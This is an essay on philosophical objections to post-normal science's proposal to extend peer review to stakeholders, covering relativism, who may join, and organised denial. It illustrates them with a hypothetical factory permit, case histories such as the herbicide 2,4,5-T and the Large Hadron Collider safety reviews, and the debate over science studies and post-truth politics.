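# Objections to extending peer review beyond scientists: relativism, membership and organised denial

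## What does it mean to extend peer review beyond scientists?

Post-normal science is an approach to using science in public decisions when the science is uncertain and the stakes are high. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed it around 1990 with pollution, industrial hazards and climate change in mind. Its best-known proposal is to widen peer review, in which scientists check one another's work. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) argued that for some problems scientists are too narrow a group to do this checking, and that people who will live with the consequences should join them.

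The idea has lasted. According to Kovacic and Funtowicz's *Post-Normal Science*, the 1993 article is still the most cited paper in the journal *Futures*, and in 2025 ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, hosted a plenary session on post-normal science in public health. The idea has also had critics from the start, and their objections are easier to follow once it is clear what outsiders would do.

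### Ordinary peer review

When a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, the editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to report on whether the methods support the conclusions. The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for changes. Funding bodies judge research proposals in much the same way. Popular histories credit Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in the seventeenth century, with starting the practice. In *Peer review*, Baldwin (2024) traces that story to a 1971 sociology paper by Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton.

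Ravetz (2012), in *Sociology of science*, listed peer review, publication and replication as science's informal system of quality assurance. A referee seldom repeats the experiment. She reads the report, and because she has done similar work, she has a fair idea of where problems are likely to be. The encyclopedia entry *Peer Review and Quality Control in Science* cites a newspaper's description of peer review as "bullet-proofing" and adds that within science it means something very different. It is a judgement by people whose shared training gives them a similar sense of what a sound result looks like.

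Funtowicz and Ravetz thought peer review had worked well enough, despite its known faults, where the uncertainties were small and nobody outside the field had much at stake in the result.

### Where the referees run out

They were concerned with problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent", and they called the kind of inquiry such problems need "post-normal science". The name plays on "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving inside a framework that nobody in the field questions.

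On many environmental questions the facts are uncertain because data are thin and experiments are impossible, so researchers rely on computer models. Funtowicz and Ravetz complained that the inputs to these models may be guesses collected from experts, and that modellers may be able to compare their results only with those of other, equally untestable models. A referee can confirm that a modeller followed the usual procedure, but it is harder to judge whether that procedure suits the problem. Funtowicz and Ravetz also quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who held that random variation, which p-values and confidence limits measure, is tiny compared with the other uncertainties in estimating, for example, the health risks of a chemical. A study can therefore satisfy a referee on every point of statistics without reducing the main uncertainty.

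Disputed values influence the work through choices that look technical. A regulator can treat a process as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or the other way round, and the same data will support opposite rulings. A toxicologist does not learn from her training which starting point to prefer.

When stakes are high and a decision is urgent, decision-makers can't rely on the usual remedy for a weak result, which is to wait for a better one. The main example is sea-level rise. Cities would have to begin work on defences and resettlement long before the forecasts became more certain, and waiting for complete facts would itself be imprudent. In a later short guide, Funtowicz adds the COVID-19 pandemic as a second case.

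The 1993 paper is unclear about how many of these conditions a problem has to meet. Its slogan lists four, but the accompanying diagram has only two axes, "systems uncertainties" and "decision stakes", and the abstract puts a problem in the post-normal zone when *either* is high. This second test is much easier to meet. A scientifically routine question that involved a lot of money or anger would qualify, and so would many local planning disputes.

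### Who joins, and what they bring

Funtowicz and Ravetz call for an "extended peer community" to deal with post-normal problems, and define it as "all those with a stake in the dialogue on the issue". Scientists remain members, and residents, patients and workers may join them. In one passage they also mention investigative journalists, lawyers and pressure groups.

They present a review community that includes everyone affected as the next step in a widening that has been going on for some time. In basic research, fellow specialists judge the work. People who use the research judge it too, without needing to understand how the researchers did it. When an engineer or a doctor handles a one-off case, the client has a say in whether the work was good, even with no technical expertise. The widening is real, but its steps differ in kind, because a client who says that a bridge design failed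 to meet her needs is not assessing the engineer's stress calculations.

The newcomers bring what the authors call "extended facts", relevant knowledge from outside published research. They list "anecdotes, informal surveys, and official information published by unofficial means", the last of which would include leaks. They insist that this knowledge complements traditional science rather than replaces it, and that it does not contest the expertise of qualified people doing accepted work in their own fields. Outsiders may, however, question the quality of that work when someone uses it in a policy dispute.

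### Four jobs and one factory

"Taking part" can mean several things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a factory that coats metal parts asks the regulator for a permit to release more solvent vapour. The rules limit the yearly average concentration at the nearest houses to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The company's consultant uses a dispersion model, which calculates how wind carries and thins the vapour, and gets an average of 2. An outside specialist checks the calculation and finds no mistake. The people in the street below the factory still object.

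They might want to help *frame the question*. The consultant asked whether the yearly average would stay under the cap. Parents of children with asthma may care more about the worst hours, and the two questions can have different answers. Air that carries 45 micrograms for 200 hours of the year and 1 microgram for the rest still averages 2. Funtowicz and Ravetz use nearly this example. They point out that an average may be adequate for general regulation and still miss damaging peaks, or harm to unusually susceptible people.

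They might *supply facts*. One resident has kept a diary of the evenings when the smell came indoors. A neighbour has gone door to door asking about headaches. An employee has passed on a maintenance log, not meant for the public, which shows that a filter was switched off on eleven nights. Each of these is a kind of extended fact on the authors' list.

They might *check the quality of the evidence*. A resident notices that the consultant took wind data from an airport on high ground twelve kilometres away, while the street lies in a hollow where cold air sits on still nights. She argues that the consultant's number deserves less trust for this street than it appears to, though she has no measurement of her own. A good referee who knew the hollow would have made the same point.

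Finally, they might *decide* whether to refuse the permit, grant it, or grant it on condition that the plant shuts down on still nights. That means weighing jobs against nuisance and risk, which an agency or an elected council normally does.

The authors explicitly say that the extended peer community should check scientific work, supply facts and help frame the problem. Checking is its purpose, and they compare people affected by a problem to the colleagues who referee a paper. On framing, they write that in post-normal science the broader community's criteria set the problem, and local knowledge can help to define it.

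Funtowicz and Ravetz are less clear about the extended peer community's role in making decisions. They never say that it should decide. They write of scientific "inputs" to a policy process and of a dialogue that includes expertise alongside local concerns, and they maintain that post-normal science is a type of science and "not merely politics or public participation". But they want the broader community's criteria to govern the evaluation of solutions as well as the setting of problems. A residents' group that may rule on whether a night-time shutdown is a good solution is doing more than checking wind data.

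Later papers by the same circle have, if anything, enlarged the claim. In *Extended Peer Communities* (2021), Meisch, Bremer and colleagues, including Funtowicz, have the new participants frame the issue, create knowledge, negotiate purposes and evaluate quality. They trace the idea partly to the "quality circles" of the management thinker W. Edwards Deming, in which any worker who suspects a fault may stop the assembly line. Applied literally to the permit, this would let the resident who doubts the wind data halt the whole procedure, which is close to a veto. In *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science* (2026), De Marchi and Funtowicz describe an environmental health case in which citizens and professionals worked together throughout the research.

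The 1993 paper explains how a dispute over a permit can grow, though it may seem small beside rising seas. If the company treats its emissions records as commercial property, the argument shifts to what the residents have a right to know. More people then have a legitimate interest in the evidence, even though the chemistry has not changed.

### The case for extension

The main argument for extending peer review is that even excellent specialists may be unable to vouch for the quality of the evidence on their own. Peer review relies on peers roughly agreeing about what good work looks like. In a post-normal dispute, every available technique is open to methodological criticism, and people also disagree about which harms count and which errors would be worse. Funtowicz and Ravetz conclude that restricting the debate over quality to specialist researchers and official experts does nothing to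 improve it. Some of what is in doubt lies outside the specialists' training, such as whether the yearly average is the right measure or whether wind readings from the airport apply to the street.

The authors add two arguments, one about knowledge and one about motive. Local people may know which data are strong and relevant, whereas a specialist's training inclines her towards general conceptions of the problem. People who will bear the harm also examine official reassurances more closely than anyone else does. The authors grant that one can object that such people are self-interested and lack theory, but answer that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own which they fail to notice. That seems right, but it shows only that neither group is enough by itself, and leaves open how to combine their judgements when they conflict.

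The real cases in the paper support some of the four jobs better than others. With Lyme disease, local citizens were the first to see a pattern in vague symptoms, which turned out to be signs of an unknown tick-borne illness. This is good evidence that outsiders can supply facts and start an inquiry, but little evidence that they can assess existing research. The AIDS case is closer to showing that they can, because patients, carers and activists scrutinised the researchers' choice of problems and their evaluation of treatments, in public and often angrily. The paper acknowledges that this made it harder to run double-blind trials, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the treatment and some patients get none.

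They also acknowledged that in 1993 most extended peer communities worked in isolation on single local issues, with no steady funding and little training. They expected the change to come most smoothly in health, and suggested that complementary medicine could in many ways serve as a model.

Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that science needs extended peer review to be effective on problems of this type. They say that they are not proposing it out of a general wish for as much democracy as possible. This makes the proposal more ambitious than a plea for fairness, and also easier to attack. If the residents turned out to be poor judges of dispersion models, someone could still argue that they had a right to take part, but Funtowicz and Ravetz's case would be weaker because it depends on extension improving the assessment of evidence.

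Critics have three main objections. The first is relativism. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) replaced truth with "quality" as the organising principle, and critics argue that if quality is the standard and people with no training in a field may judge its evidence, nothing separates expertise from opinion. The second objection concerns membership. Almost anyone can claim a stake in a large enough issue, so the proposal gives no principled rule for who may join. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later tried to fill this gap. The third objection is organised denial. A company or movement that wants a well-supported finding to look unsettled also has a stake, so an extended peer community would admit it as a peer.

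## Does extension turn expertise into mere opinion?

The residents below the coating factory have no training in dispersion modelling, and under Funtowicz and Ravetz's proposal they would help to judge the consultant's evidence anyway. Step by step, the argument that this leaves nothing to separate expertise from opinion goes like this:

1. On post-normal problems, specialists' judgements about evidence depend partly on values.
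2. A judgement that depends partly on values is no better supported than a rival judgement, except by the standards of some group.
3. If a specialist's judgement is no better supported than its rivals, it deserves no more weight than anyone else's.
4. Post-normal science invites everyone with a stake to judge the evidence.

Conclusion: in an extended peer community, a specialist's finding deserves no more weight than a stakeholder's opinion.

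Funtowicz and Ravetz accept that values enter specialists' judgements, and they do invite everyone with a stake into peer review. Their claim about values is well supported. They point out that a regulator has to choose whether to presume a process safe or dangerous, and that researchers usually set the statistical threshold at a conventional level without asking whether a false positive or a false negative would be worse.

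So the argument depends on the two steps in between, from values to relativism and from relativism to equal weight.

### Three meanings of relativism

People use the word "relativism" for three different positions, and it is possible to hold any one of them without the others.

Sociologists of science use the term "relativism" for a research method. Since the 1970s they have studied how scientists come to agree on a result, and in 1976 David Bloor proposed that they follow the symmetry principle, which requires them to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. A historian who ignored this rule might say that some astronomers accepted a correct theory because of the evidence, while others held on to a wrong one because of their religion. Bloor would have her ask the same questions about both groups, such as who taught them and whom they trusted.

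In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) give a practical reason for not assuming that a scientific consensus was right when explaining how scientists reached it. Anyone who makes that assumption risks arguing in a circle, since she knows the result is true largely because the scientists agreed on it.

The rule has limited consequences. Lynch (2017) explains in *STS, symmetry and post-truth* that the sociologist sets aside her own view of who was right while she writes the explanation, and she may go on holding that view. (STS is science and technology studies, the wider field.) Lynch leaves open whether anyone can do this. But Bloor described symmetry as a procedure and denied that it was a metaphysical position. Collins, who called himself a relativist in this sense, also published experimental work on spoon bending in *Nature* in 1975. He and Evans see no conflict,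 because a relativist about method can still do science as though there were something to find out.

Relativism about truth is the much stronger claim that one statement can be better supported than another only by the standards of some group. On this view, an epidemiologist who says smoking causes cancer is right by the standards of epidemiology, but nobody can say those standards are better than an astrologer's.

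The demand for equal weight is a rule for running a meeting, under which the group counts each participant's assessment of the evidence equally, whatever their background.

With these meanings separated, the step from values to relativism looks weak, because values affect only part of a judgement and the rest can still be corrected in the ordinary way. Two toxicologists who disagree about how much evidence should be enough to ban a chemical can still agree that 9 of the 100 exposed animals developed tumours, compared with 4 of the 100 unexposed ones. A third person who read the same results as showing 40 tumours would be wrong, whichever threshold anyone preferred.

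The step to equal weight also fails, because someone can decline to refute the relativist and still refuse to count everyone's assessment equally. Collins and Evans, for example, don't claim that scientists have special access to truth, since they think the sociology of the previous thirty years made that claim very hard to defend. But they still want specialists to have the last word on questions inside an esoteric specialism, such as the detection of gravitational waves. Their reason is that they like that kind of society, and they write that people sometimes have to make such judgements "without timeless intellectual justification".

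### What post-normal science says about truth and weight

Funtowicz and Ravetz do not use the symmetry principle in their 1993 paper. They came to extended peer review from the practical problem of checking risk assessments. It is fairer to ask whether they were relativists about truth, because some of their sentences sound that way. They want a science that assumes "a plurality of legitimate perspectives", and they compare its practice to a democratic society that tolerates diversity. They write that in post-normal science nobody can realistically separate facts from values. On sea-level rise they go further and call the scientific inputs "soft" and the value commitments "hard".

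In context, most of this is milder than it sounds. In the sea-level passage, they argue that public commitment will matter more than any forecast to the success of a resettlement policy. They don't suggest that it affects the sea level itself. They also distance themselves from post-modern thought, which they describe as unrestrained criticism of a culture's assumptions and say "flirts with nihilism and despair". They offer post-normal science as an alternative.

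Better evidence that Funtowicz and Ravetz were not relativists comes from the tools they built. They had developed a notation called NUSAP for grading the uncertainty of numbers meant for use in policy. It separates inexactness, which ordinary statistics can handle, from unreliability, which takes professional judgement to assess, and both from the point where knowledge gives way to ignorance. A grading scheme makes sense only if some evidence is worse than other evidence. They also complained that computer models had in many cases become substitutes for "disciplined thought and scientific rigour", and a relativist would have little reason to object to that.

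They also worried about participants who ignore evidence against a view they have already settled on, and asked whether such people belong in an extended peer community. Nobody who thought all claims equally well supported would ask this. Their answer is less impressive. They say traditional science has always had such members and has kept up its standards through a shared commitment to integrity. They leave it as a future task to work out how a mixed group of residents, companies and campaigners would acquire that commitment.

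Replacing truth with "quality" causes a subtler problem, because quality is judged partly by purpose. The regulator may rate the factory's yearly average of 2 micrograms as good evidence while a parent rates it as poor, and both can be right. This is not relativism about truth, since neither can correctly claim that the average is 7. But a careless reader could slide from "this evidence is poor for my purpose" to "this evidence is false for me", and the paper does not explicitly warn against this.

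Funtowicz and Ravetz say little about whether different kinds of expertise should carry equal weight. They don't challenge qualified people's expertise in its accepted sphere, which suggests unequal weights. But they also describe scientific expertise as taking "its place at the table with local and environmental concerns", which could mean that it is one contribution among several. Collins and Evans object to this vagueness. They say that post-normal science treats different types of expertise and knowledge "as if they were interchangeable" and mixes up a technical phase of decision-making with a political one.

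That seems to me the version of the objection that holds up. Funtowicz and Ravetz don't claim that everyone's assessment counts equally, but they give no rule for making some count more. Without such a rule, a chairwoman who has to weigh a resident's smell diary against a dispersion model may well go with whichever view has more supporters.

### Politics already inside science

Defenders of wider participation sometimes argue that science was never free of politics, so there is no pure science to protect from outsiders. Collins and Evans respond with Steven Shapin's study of a dispute in nineteenth-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. Shapin found that what the brain anatomists in the dispute reported seeing matched their positions in the city's politics.

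Collins and Evans accept the finding, and Collins was among the first to describe political influence at the centre of scientific disputes. But they argue that finding an influence does not make it legitimate, so it does not follow that the anatomists should have asked Edinburgh's politicians for their views on brain structure. They compare science to the courts. If a researcher showed that judges' politics affected their verdicts, we would have a reason to reduce the effect, and nobody would take her study as permission to increase it.

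I think they are right, and their argument rules out one way of defending extension, but it is less clear how much of Funtowicz and Ravetz's own proposal it rules out. Brain structure is a question for a few specialists, and Collins and Evans say explicitly that the case for leaving everything to specialists does not carry over to science that directly affects the public. In the permit dispute, a resident who wants the plant to stay open for the sake of jobs should have no influence on the modelled concentration. Her view of whether to worry more about the average or the peaks is also a value, but it should inform the choice of what to model. Funtowicz and Ravetz ask for values to be explicit, which helps people choose what to model but would do harm if they used it to bargain over the concentration itself.

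The argument also works only for people who already accept the norms of "Western science", as its authors call it. Under those norms, nobody would openly endorse a political input to a finding. The authors admit this limit and say that their whole paper depends on people accepting those norms.

### Could a relativist accuse the tobacco industry?

Collins and Evans also argue that a thorough relativist would have to give up criticisms we want to make. Their example is the charge that the tobacco industry spent years falsifying the implications of epidemiological studies in order to sell cigarettes. If science is entirely political, the industry merely had a point of view, which its opponents could fight politically but could not call wrong. They make the same point about estimates of how many Scuds the Patriot missile shot down in the Gulf War. We want to say that interested parties' estimates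 were *illegitimately* affected by their interests, but a relativist can say only that they were affected.

They add that academics would lose the most from such a view, because their only power comes from the legitimacy of their arguments. Fifteen years later, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017) repeated the point in *STS as science or politics*, with oil companies alongside tobacco. They write that their colleagues are horrified to learn that companies pay scientists to keep up a controversy that no longer exists among experts, and that people who believed science was merely another kind of politics would have no reason to be horrified.

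A relativist can still call a company dishonest if its own staff privately believed the studies that it disputed in public. Lying is saying what you believe to be false, so she can identify a lie without a neutral standard of evidence. But she has no grounds for criticising a company whose staff have sincerely convinced themselves of a bad reading of the data, and such companies can do just as much damage.

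Collins and Evans aimed the tobacco argument at "standpoint science", the view that a group's position in society alone entitles it to a say in the content of science. They did not aim it at post-normal science, so quoting it as though they had would be unfair. Funtowicz and Ravetz can accuse the tobacco industry of falsification, because falsified evidence is low-quality evidence for any honest purpose.

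### When popular campaigns were wrong

A critic may accept all of this and still object on practical grounds that the public will often get it wrong if allowed to judge evidence. Collins and Evans list several cases.

In the mid-1940s a company launched AD-X2, an additive for car batteries. Government scientific advisers concluded that it had no significant effect. Industrial and individual users supported an intense lobbying campaign for it, and the director of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He was reinstated after scientists protested. The additive stayed on sale until the mid-1960s.

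Greenpeace, with the support of much of the public, blocked the disposal of the Brent Spar oil platform and later had to admit that its scientific assessment was wrong. American citizen groups campaigned for Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that the US Food and Drug Administration had labelled a hoax. When Collins and Evans were writing, British parents were refusing the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) because of an alleged link with autism that had almost no support among scientists.

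These cases show that a large and sincere group of users can be wrong. They can't be used to estimate how often the public is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often than experts are, because Collins and Evans picked them as examples of failure and give each one a sentence or two. Collins and Evans conclude only that this sort of history needs studying before anyone credits "the public" as a whole with expertise. The cases were also campaigns, which have no procedure for revising their views, rather than extended peer communities working as Funtowicz and Ravetz describe.

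Brent Spar differs from the others in that Greenpeace's error concerned the facts about one platform. Someone could accept the corrected assessment in full and still think that companies should not dump platforms at sea.

AD-X2 is the most awkward case for post-normal science because its users had the first-hand experience that Funtowicz and Ravetz say experts lack, yet that experience could not show whether the additive worked. A driver whose battery recovers after a dose does not know what the battery would have done without it. Finding out requires comparing treated batteries with untreated ones. The parents who feared the MMR vaccine were in the same position. A mother can say better than anyone when her son's symptoms began, but researchers have to compare large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children to learn whether the vaccine caused the symptoms.

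The other reason concerns which problems qualify for extended review. On the looser of Funtowicz and Ravetz's two tests, high stakes are enough to make a problem post-normal even when the science is fairly clear. The sociologist Steven Yearley, whom Collins and Evans cite, doubted that extended review is needed when the stakes are high or the science is uncertain, but not both. The battery dispute supports his doubt, because if high stakes were enough, the lobbyists could have qualified their product for extended review just by campaigning more loudly for it.

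### Farm workers and a weedkiller

In the British dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T, a scientific advisory committee concluded that the chemical was safe to use as long as people took appropriate precautions. The farm workers who sprayed it answered that nobody could take those precautions in their working conditions, so it wasn't safe.

The committee's finding can be written as a conditional: *if* workers take the precautions, spraying is safe. The workers could accept this and still reject the verdict that spraying is safe, because the verdict also assumes that workers on real farms do take the precautions. They disputed that assumption, and without it the verdict doesn't follow, even if the toxicology is perfect.

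The committee had made a factual assumption about working conditions, and the workers knew it was false because they worked in those conditions every day. An inspector could have settled the matter by spending a week on a few farms. We don't need relativism to explain the disagreement, because both groups were describing the same reality and applying the same standards of truth.

The case also shows why the farm workers deserve a hearing that the AD-X2 users don't, although both spoke from experience. The workers testified about something they could observe directly, while the battery users testified about cause and effect, which they couldn't observe. Collins and colleagues argue that people feel indignant that officials ignored the farm workers because they think the workers had real expertise to offer, not just because the workers were underdogs.

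The workers' evidence also had limits. It showed that the committee was not justified in calling the herbicide safe as people used it, but finding out how much harm the herbicide was doing would still have required medical studies of the people who sprayed it.

This case is close to a counterexample to the relativism objection. People without scientific training assessed official advice, and the assessment improved. Expertise did not become mere opinion, because the workers were right about a fact that could be checked. But the case gives post-normal science only limited support, because it favours including people who know something relevant, while Funtowicz and Ravetz's definition includes everyone with a stake.

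### Did science studies help to create "post-truth" politics?

In 2016 Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as relating to circumstances in which objective facts shape public opinion less than emotion and personal belief do. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, scholars in science studies began to argue about whether their field had contributed to post-truth politics. The sociologist Steve Fuller said it had and should be proud. He saw such politics as the symmetry principle applied to everything.

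Sismondo (2017), in *Post-truth?*, an editorial in *Social Studies of Science*, argued that opening up the production of knowledge to more people doesn't devalue knowledge. He pointed out that his field had shown in detail how much equipment, effort and checking it takes to establish a fact. When its scholars say that a fact "could be otherwise", they rarely mean that it could *easily* be otherwise. He also argued that a Twitter account alone does not produce knowledge. His colleagues' debates about the nature of expertise seemed "oddly irrelevant" to him when voters were rejecting expertise wholesale.

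Collins, Evans and Weinel thought he was rewriting the field's history. They said that before the 1970s, people assumed scientific work alone was enough to make a scientific truth. In their account, the new sociology made that work hard to distinguish from political work, and so let democratic politics into science along with every other kind, including the politics of the populist right. They also pointed out that effort can't separate knowledge from post-truth, because propagandists such as Goebbels work hard too. They thought the useful question was what kind of work goes into each.

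Lynch replied that both Fuller and Collins's group had extended symmetry far beyond its original meaning. Bloor's rule covers how sociologists should explain a controversy, but not who should win it. Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to think that a small academic field had supplied the methods for manufacturing controversies. He also noted that many of the disputes were about ordinary facts, such as the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration, for which nobody needs a theory of science. He conceded that if his colleagues had turned symmetry into a tool for disparaging established science, then misunderstanding of it was widespread in the field.

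Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, objected to the word "post-truth" because it implies an earlier age in which truth guided politics, and they say there wasn't one. In their account, people were rejecting particular truths that fitted badly with life in declining industrial towns, such as the benefits of free trade, rather than truth in general. They cite a 2016 British poll in which 85 per cent of people wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Sismondo's picture of wholesale rejection. They propose that governments explain who produced a public fact, whose concerns it addressed, and what chance others had to debate it. That would help the residents below the factory see why the consultant modelled the yearly average, but it wouldn't tell them whether he got it right.

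Lynch has the stronger argument about cause. Nobody in the exchange traced a political campaign back to a sociology department. Jasanoff and Simmet's history also suggests a different origin. American businesses that distrusted the new federal agencies pressed for the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, thirty years before Bloor's book. The Act let them challenge official facts in court, and interests of every kind then used it. The Science Creative Quarterly's *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* also reports no evidence of a causal link.

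Collins and his colleagues claimed only that the field's views were *consistent* with post-truth, whatever effects those views had. That is true but weak, since a method that takes no side in a controversy is consistent with almost any view of who should win. They argue more persuasively that scholars who treat every challenge to expert knowledge as a sign that somebody was left out have no reply when a populist politician turns up with a large and angry public. They say the MMR debates had already shown this in the late 1990s. *Science Studies and its Mea Culpas* supports a similar charge, first made by the physicist Alan Sokal, that science studies would weaken the left's ability to answer anti-science politics on the right.

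Post-normal science is open to the charge of turning expertise into mere opinion to the extent that it doesn't say how to weigh assessments, and the larger role that Meisch, Bremer and colleagues gave participants in 2021 makes this gap more serious. Their comparison with the assembly line also suggests a partial answer. A worker may stop the line, but she can still be wrong about the fault, so someone checks the part and restarts the line if it is sound. For the permit dispute, Funtowicz and Ravetz don't say who would check if the resident and the consultant still disagreed about the wind.

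## Is there a principled rule for who may join?

Funtowicz and Ravetz would let everyone with a stake in the issue join the extended peer community. Whether that is a good rule depends on why we want people to take part. *Participatory Modelling and the Local Governance of the Politics of UK Air Pollution* (Yearley, Cinderby and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two arguments for involving the public. One is that citizens of a democracy simply have a right to a role in environmental policy. The other is that laypeople may know things that official experts don't.

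If participation is a right, a stake is a sensible qualification for it, just as living in a town qualifies someone to vote there. But Funtowicz and Ravetz want better assessments of evidence, so for them a stake can only be a sign that someone probably knows something useful. It is often a good sign, but a rule based on it can admit people who know nothing useful and exclude people with relevant knowledge.

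### When stake and knowledge come apart

The people with a stake in a dispute over one factory might all live within a few streets of it, but everyone has a stake in a dispute over sea-level rise. Funtowicz and Ravetz accept this and write of an "ever-growing set of legitimate participants". They also count future generations, other species and the planetary environment among the new stakeholders. Somebody has to speak for these, and the 1993 paper has no method for choosing between two people who both claim to represent the same species.

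Collins and Evans compare the question with setting interest rates. Every borrower and saver has a stake in interest rates, yet in Britain a committee of economists sets them, and Collins and Evans saw little pressure on the US Federal Reserve to become more participatory. A supporter of extension could rightly reply that people's acceptance of these arrangements shows only what they are used to. But the British arrangement also shows that a stake can give people a say in the aim without a say in the technical work. Voters can vote out a government that sets a bad inflation target, while the committee works out how to meet it.

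The stake rule also admits people whose stake is a reason to distrust them. The coating company has more money at stake in the permit decision than any resident does, so it qualifies at least as easily. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer the objection about self-interest by saying that experts have biases too, but that argument supports admitting the company as much as the residents.

Interested parties with money and staff are also more likely to turn up, while others may stay away, so a forum open to every stakeholder can end up with only one side present. Collins and Evans cite the technology scholar Arie Rip, who described energy conferences in Holland and Austria. Pro-nuclear groups dominated them so thoroughly that the public they hoped to persuade stayed away. In the United States, opponents of the herbicide 2,4,5-T refused to attend a second conference on the dispute because they felt the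 first had co-opted them.

The rule can also exclude people who know a great deal but have no stake in the decision. An inspector who visited the factory for twenty years and then retired to another city has no stake in the permit. In their more recent account, Kovacic and Funtowicz describe extended peers as "ordinary people who bring valuable experiential and contextual knowledge". That description would include the inspector, but it is a different rule because it would exclude a householder who had a large stake but no relevant knowledge to contribute.

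Such people can be hard to find, partly because they may not realise that they know anything. Meisch and colleagues write about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and struggle to put into words, such as a gardener's sense of when to till. In one of the two projects they describe, researchers look for this knowledge in schools, conservation groups and places such as a café in Bergen, Norway. The researchers spend 12 to 18 months observing and interviewing people there before bringing anyone together to discuss what they know. A regulator who invites stakeholders to apply through a notice in the local paper will not learn the same things before applications close.

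### The physicists and the black hole

Experts can have a stake in the questions they assess, just as other people can. The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider are an example. The collider is a particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and it started up in 2008. Critics said that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. If they were right, every living person had a stake in the evidence. The people best able to assess that evidence also had their own careers at stake.

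Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how CERN's management appointed a safety group in 2007 whose five members were all physicists from its own Theory Division. The group relied on a long technical paper by two authors. One belonged to the group, and the other expected to take up a visiting position at CERN that the laboratory had already approved.

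The safety argument had also changed more than once. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions this one could. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any such black hole would rapidly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that claim questioned it. The 2008 paper turned to astronomy instead, arguing that black holes from the collider would either grow too slowly to be dangerous or be of a kind that observations of certain white dwarfs could rule out.

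In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson reads this as a sign that CERN wanted a particular result. Ellis may have meant only that existing evidence had already answered the question. In the same interview he said that every new worry came back to the argument from cosmic rays, which have been striking the Earth at very high energies for billions of years without destroying it.

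Johnson says that none of this makes the collider dangerous, but his evidence does undermine the opposite rule, that nobody with a stake may join. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and Johnson describes the rest as their friends and acquaintances. Barring them all would leave hardly anyone who could follow the calculations. The theorists who overturned the 1999 assurance were physicists too, so people in a close-knit field can still catch each other's mistakes.

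His advice to courts is to hear interested experts and trust them somewhat less. A judge should ask whose career depends on the answer. She should also ask how many judgement calls the safety argument contains, because bias can affect a long chain of assumptions more than a simple sum. This seems better than either rule, and a regulator could apply it to residents and companies as well as to physicists. But it helps decide how far to believe people who have already been admitted, not whom to admit.

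### No criteria for entry

In an appendix to their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans complained that post-normal science treats different kinds of expertise as interchangeable. They also said it was not obvious how anyone would establish the membership of an extended peer community or maintain criteria for inclusion and exclusion. The complaints are connected because, if a smell diary and a dispersion model count as the same sort of contribution, the only criterion left for membership is whether an applicant cares about the issue.

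The verdict is fair to the 1993 paper, although it did anticipate the question. It said that establishing the "legitimacy and competence" of participants would involve broader social and cultural institutions and movements. This leaves the problem to society without saying what society should look for. Kovacic and Funtowicz now acknowledge that a community may come to see some participants as obstructive or illegitimate, because their continued presence deepens mistrust. They don't say who should decide whether that perception is right.

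Collins and Evans also report two difficulties raised by Steven Yearley, both of which arise before anyone applies to join. First, he doubts whether review should be extended when only the uncertainty or only the stakes are high, as in cosmology and major industrial disasters respectively. Cosmologists are deeply uncertain about the early universe, but the answer has few practical consequences. An explosion at a chemical plant matters greatly to the town around it, but engineers may quickly establish that a corroded valve caused it, and consulting everyone in the town would add little to that finding.

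Yearley also argues that people will disagree about whether an issue is post-normal at all. The coating company would say that its permit calls for a routine calculation, while the residents would say that nobody knows what happens to the vapour on still nights. Somebody has to settle this before the stake rule can apply. If the specialists do it, they can keep everyone else out by declaring the problem routine. If the extended community does it, that community has to exist before anyone has decided that there should be one. Even supporters of the approach, such as Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche (2017) in *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science*, concede that the classification is open to dispute, since people can differ over how high the stakes and uncertainties are.

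Yearley thought that focus groups could do something like the extended review Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind, and he tested their framework on local people's understanding of an air-quality model in *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* (2000). In *Participation and expert knowledge* (2001), Yearley, Forrester and Bailey reported that the public assessed such a model more broadly than Funtowicz and Ravetz suggest. People tried to judge whether the model was sound and useful, and also considered what else the money could have paid for and what political purpose the model was likely to serve. All of these concerns are reasonable, but they call for different qualifications. For example, a resident who can tell that the model is wrong about her street may not know what else the council could have bought.

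### Nobody at the door

A defender of post-normal science can answer that its critics have mistaken a description for a set of instructions. Farrell (2011), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, argues that the idea began as an observation that once a technical question becomes politically contested, people outside science start to review the evidence whether or not they are invited. On this view, extended review will happen anyway, so the question is how to manage it. Farrell adds that the early texts never claimed to resolve the disputes that come with it.

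Her two examples are the effort to clean up severe contamination in the German city of Bitterfeld and the decision to evict the Parakuiyo Maasai from wetlands on the Usangu plains in Tanzania. She treats both as cases of extended peer review that was already under way. The eviction shows that extending peer review in this sense need not favour the weaker party.

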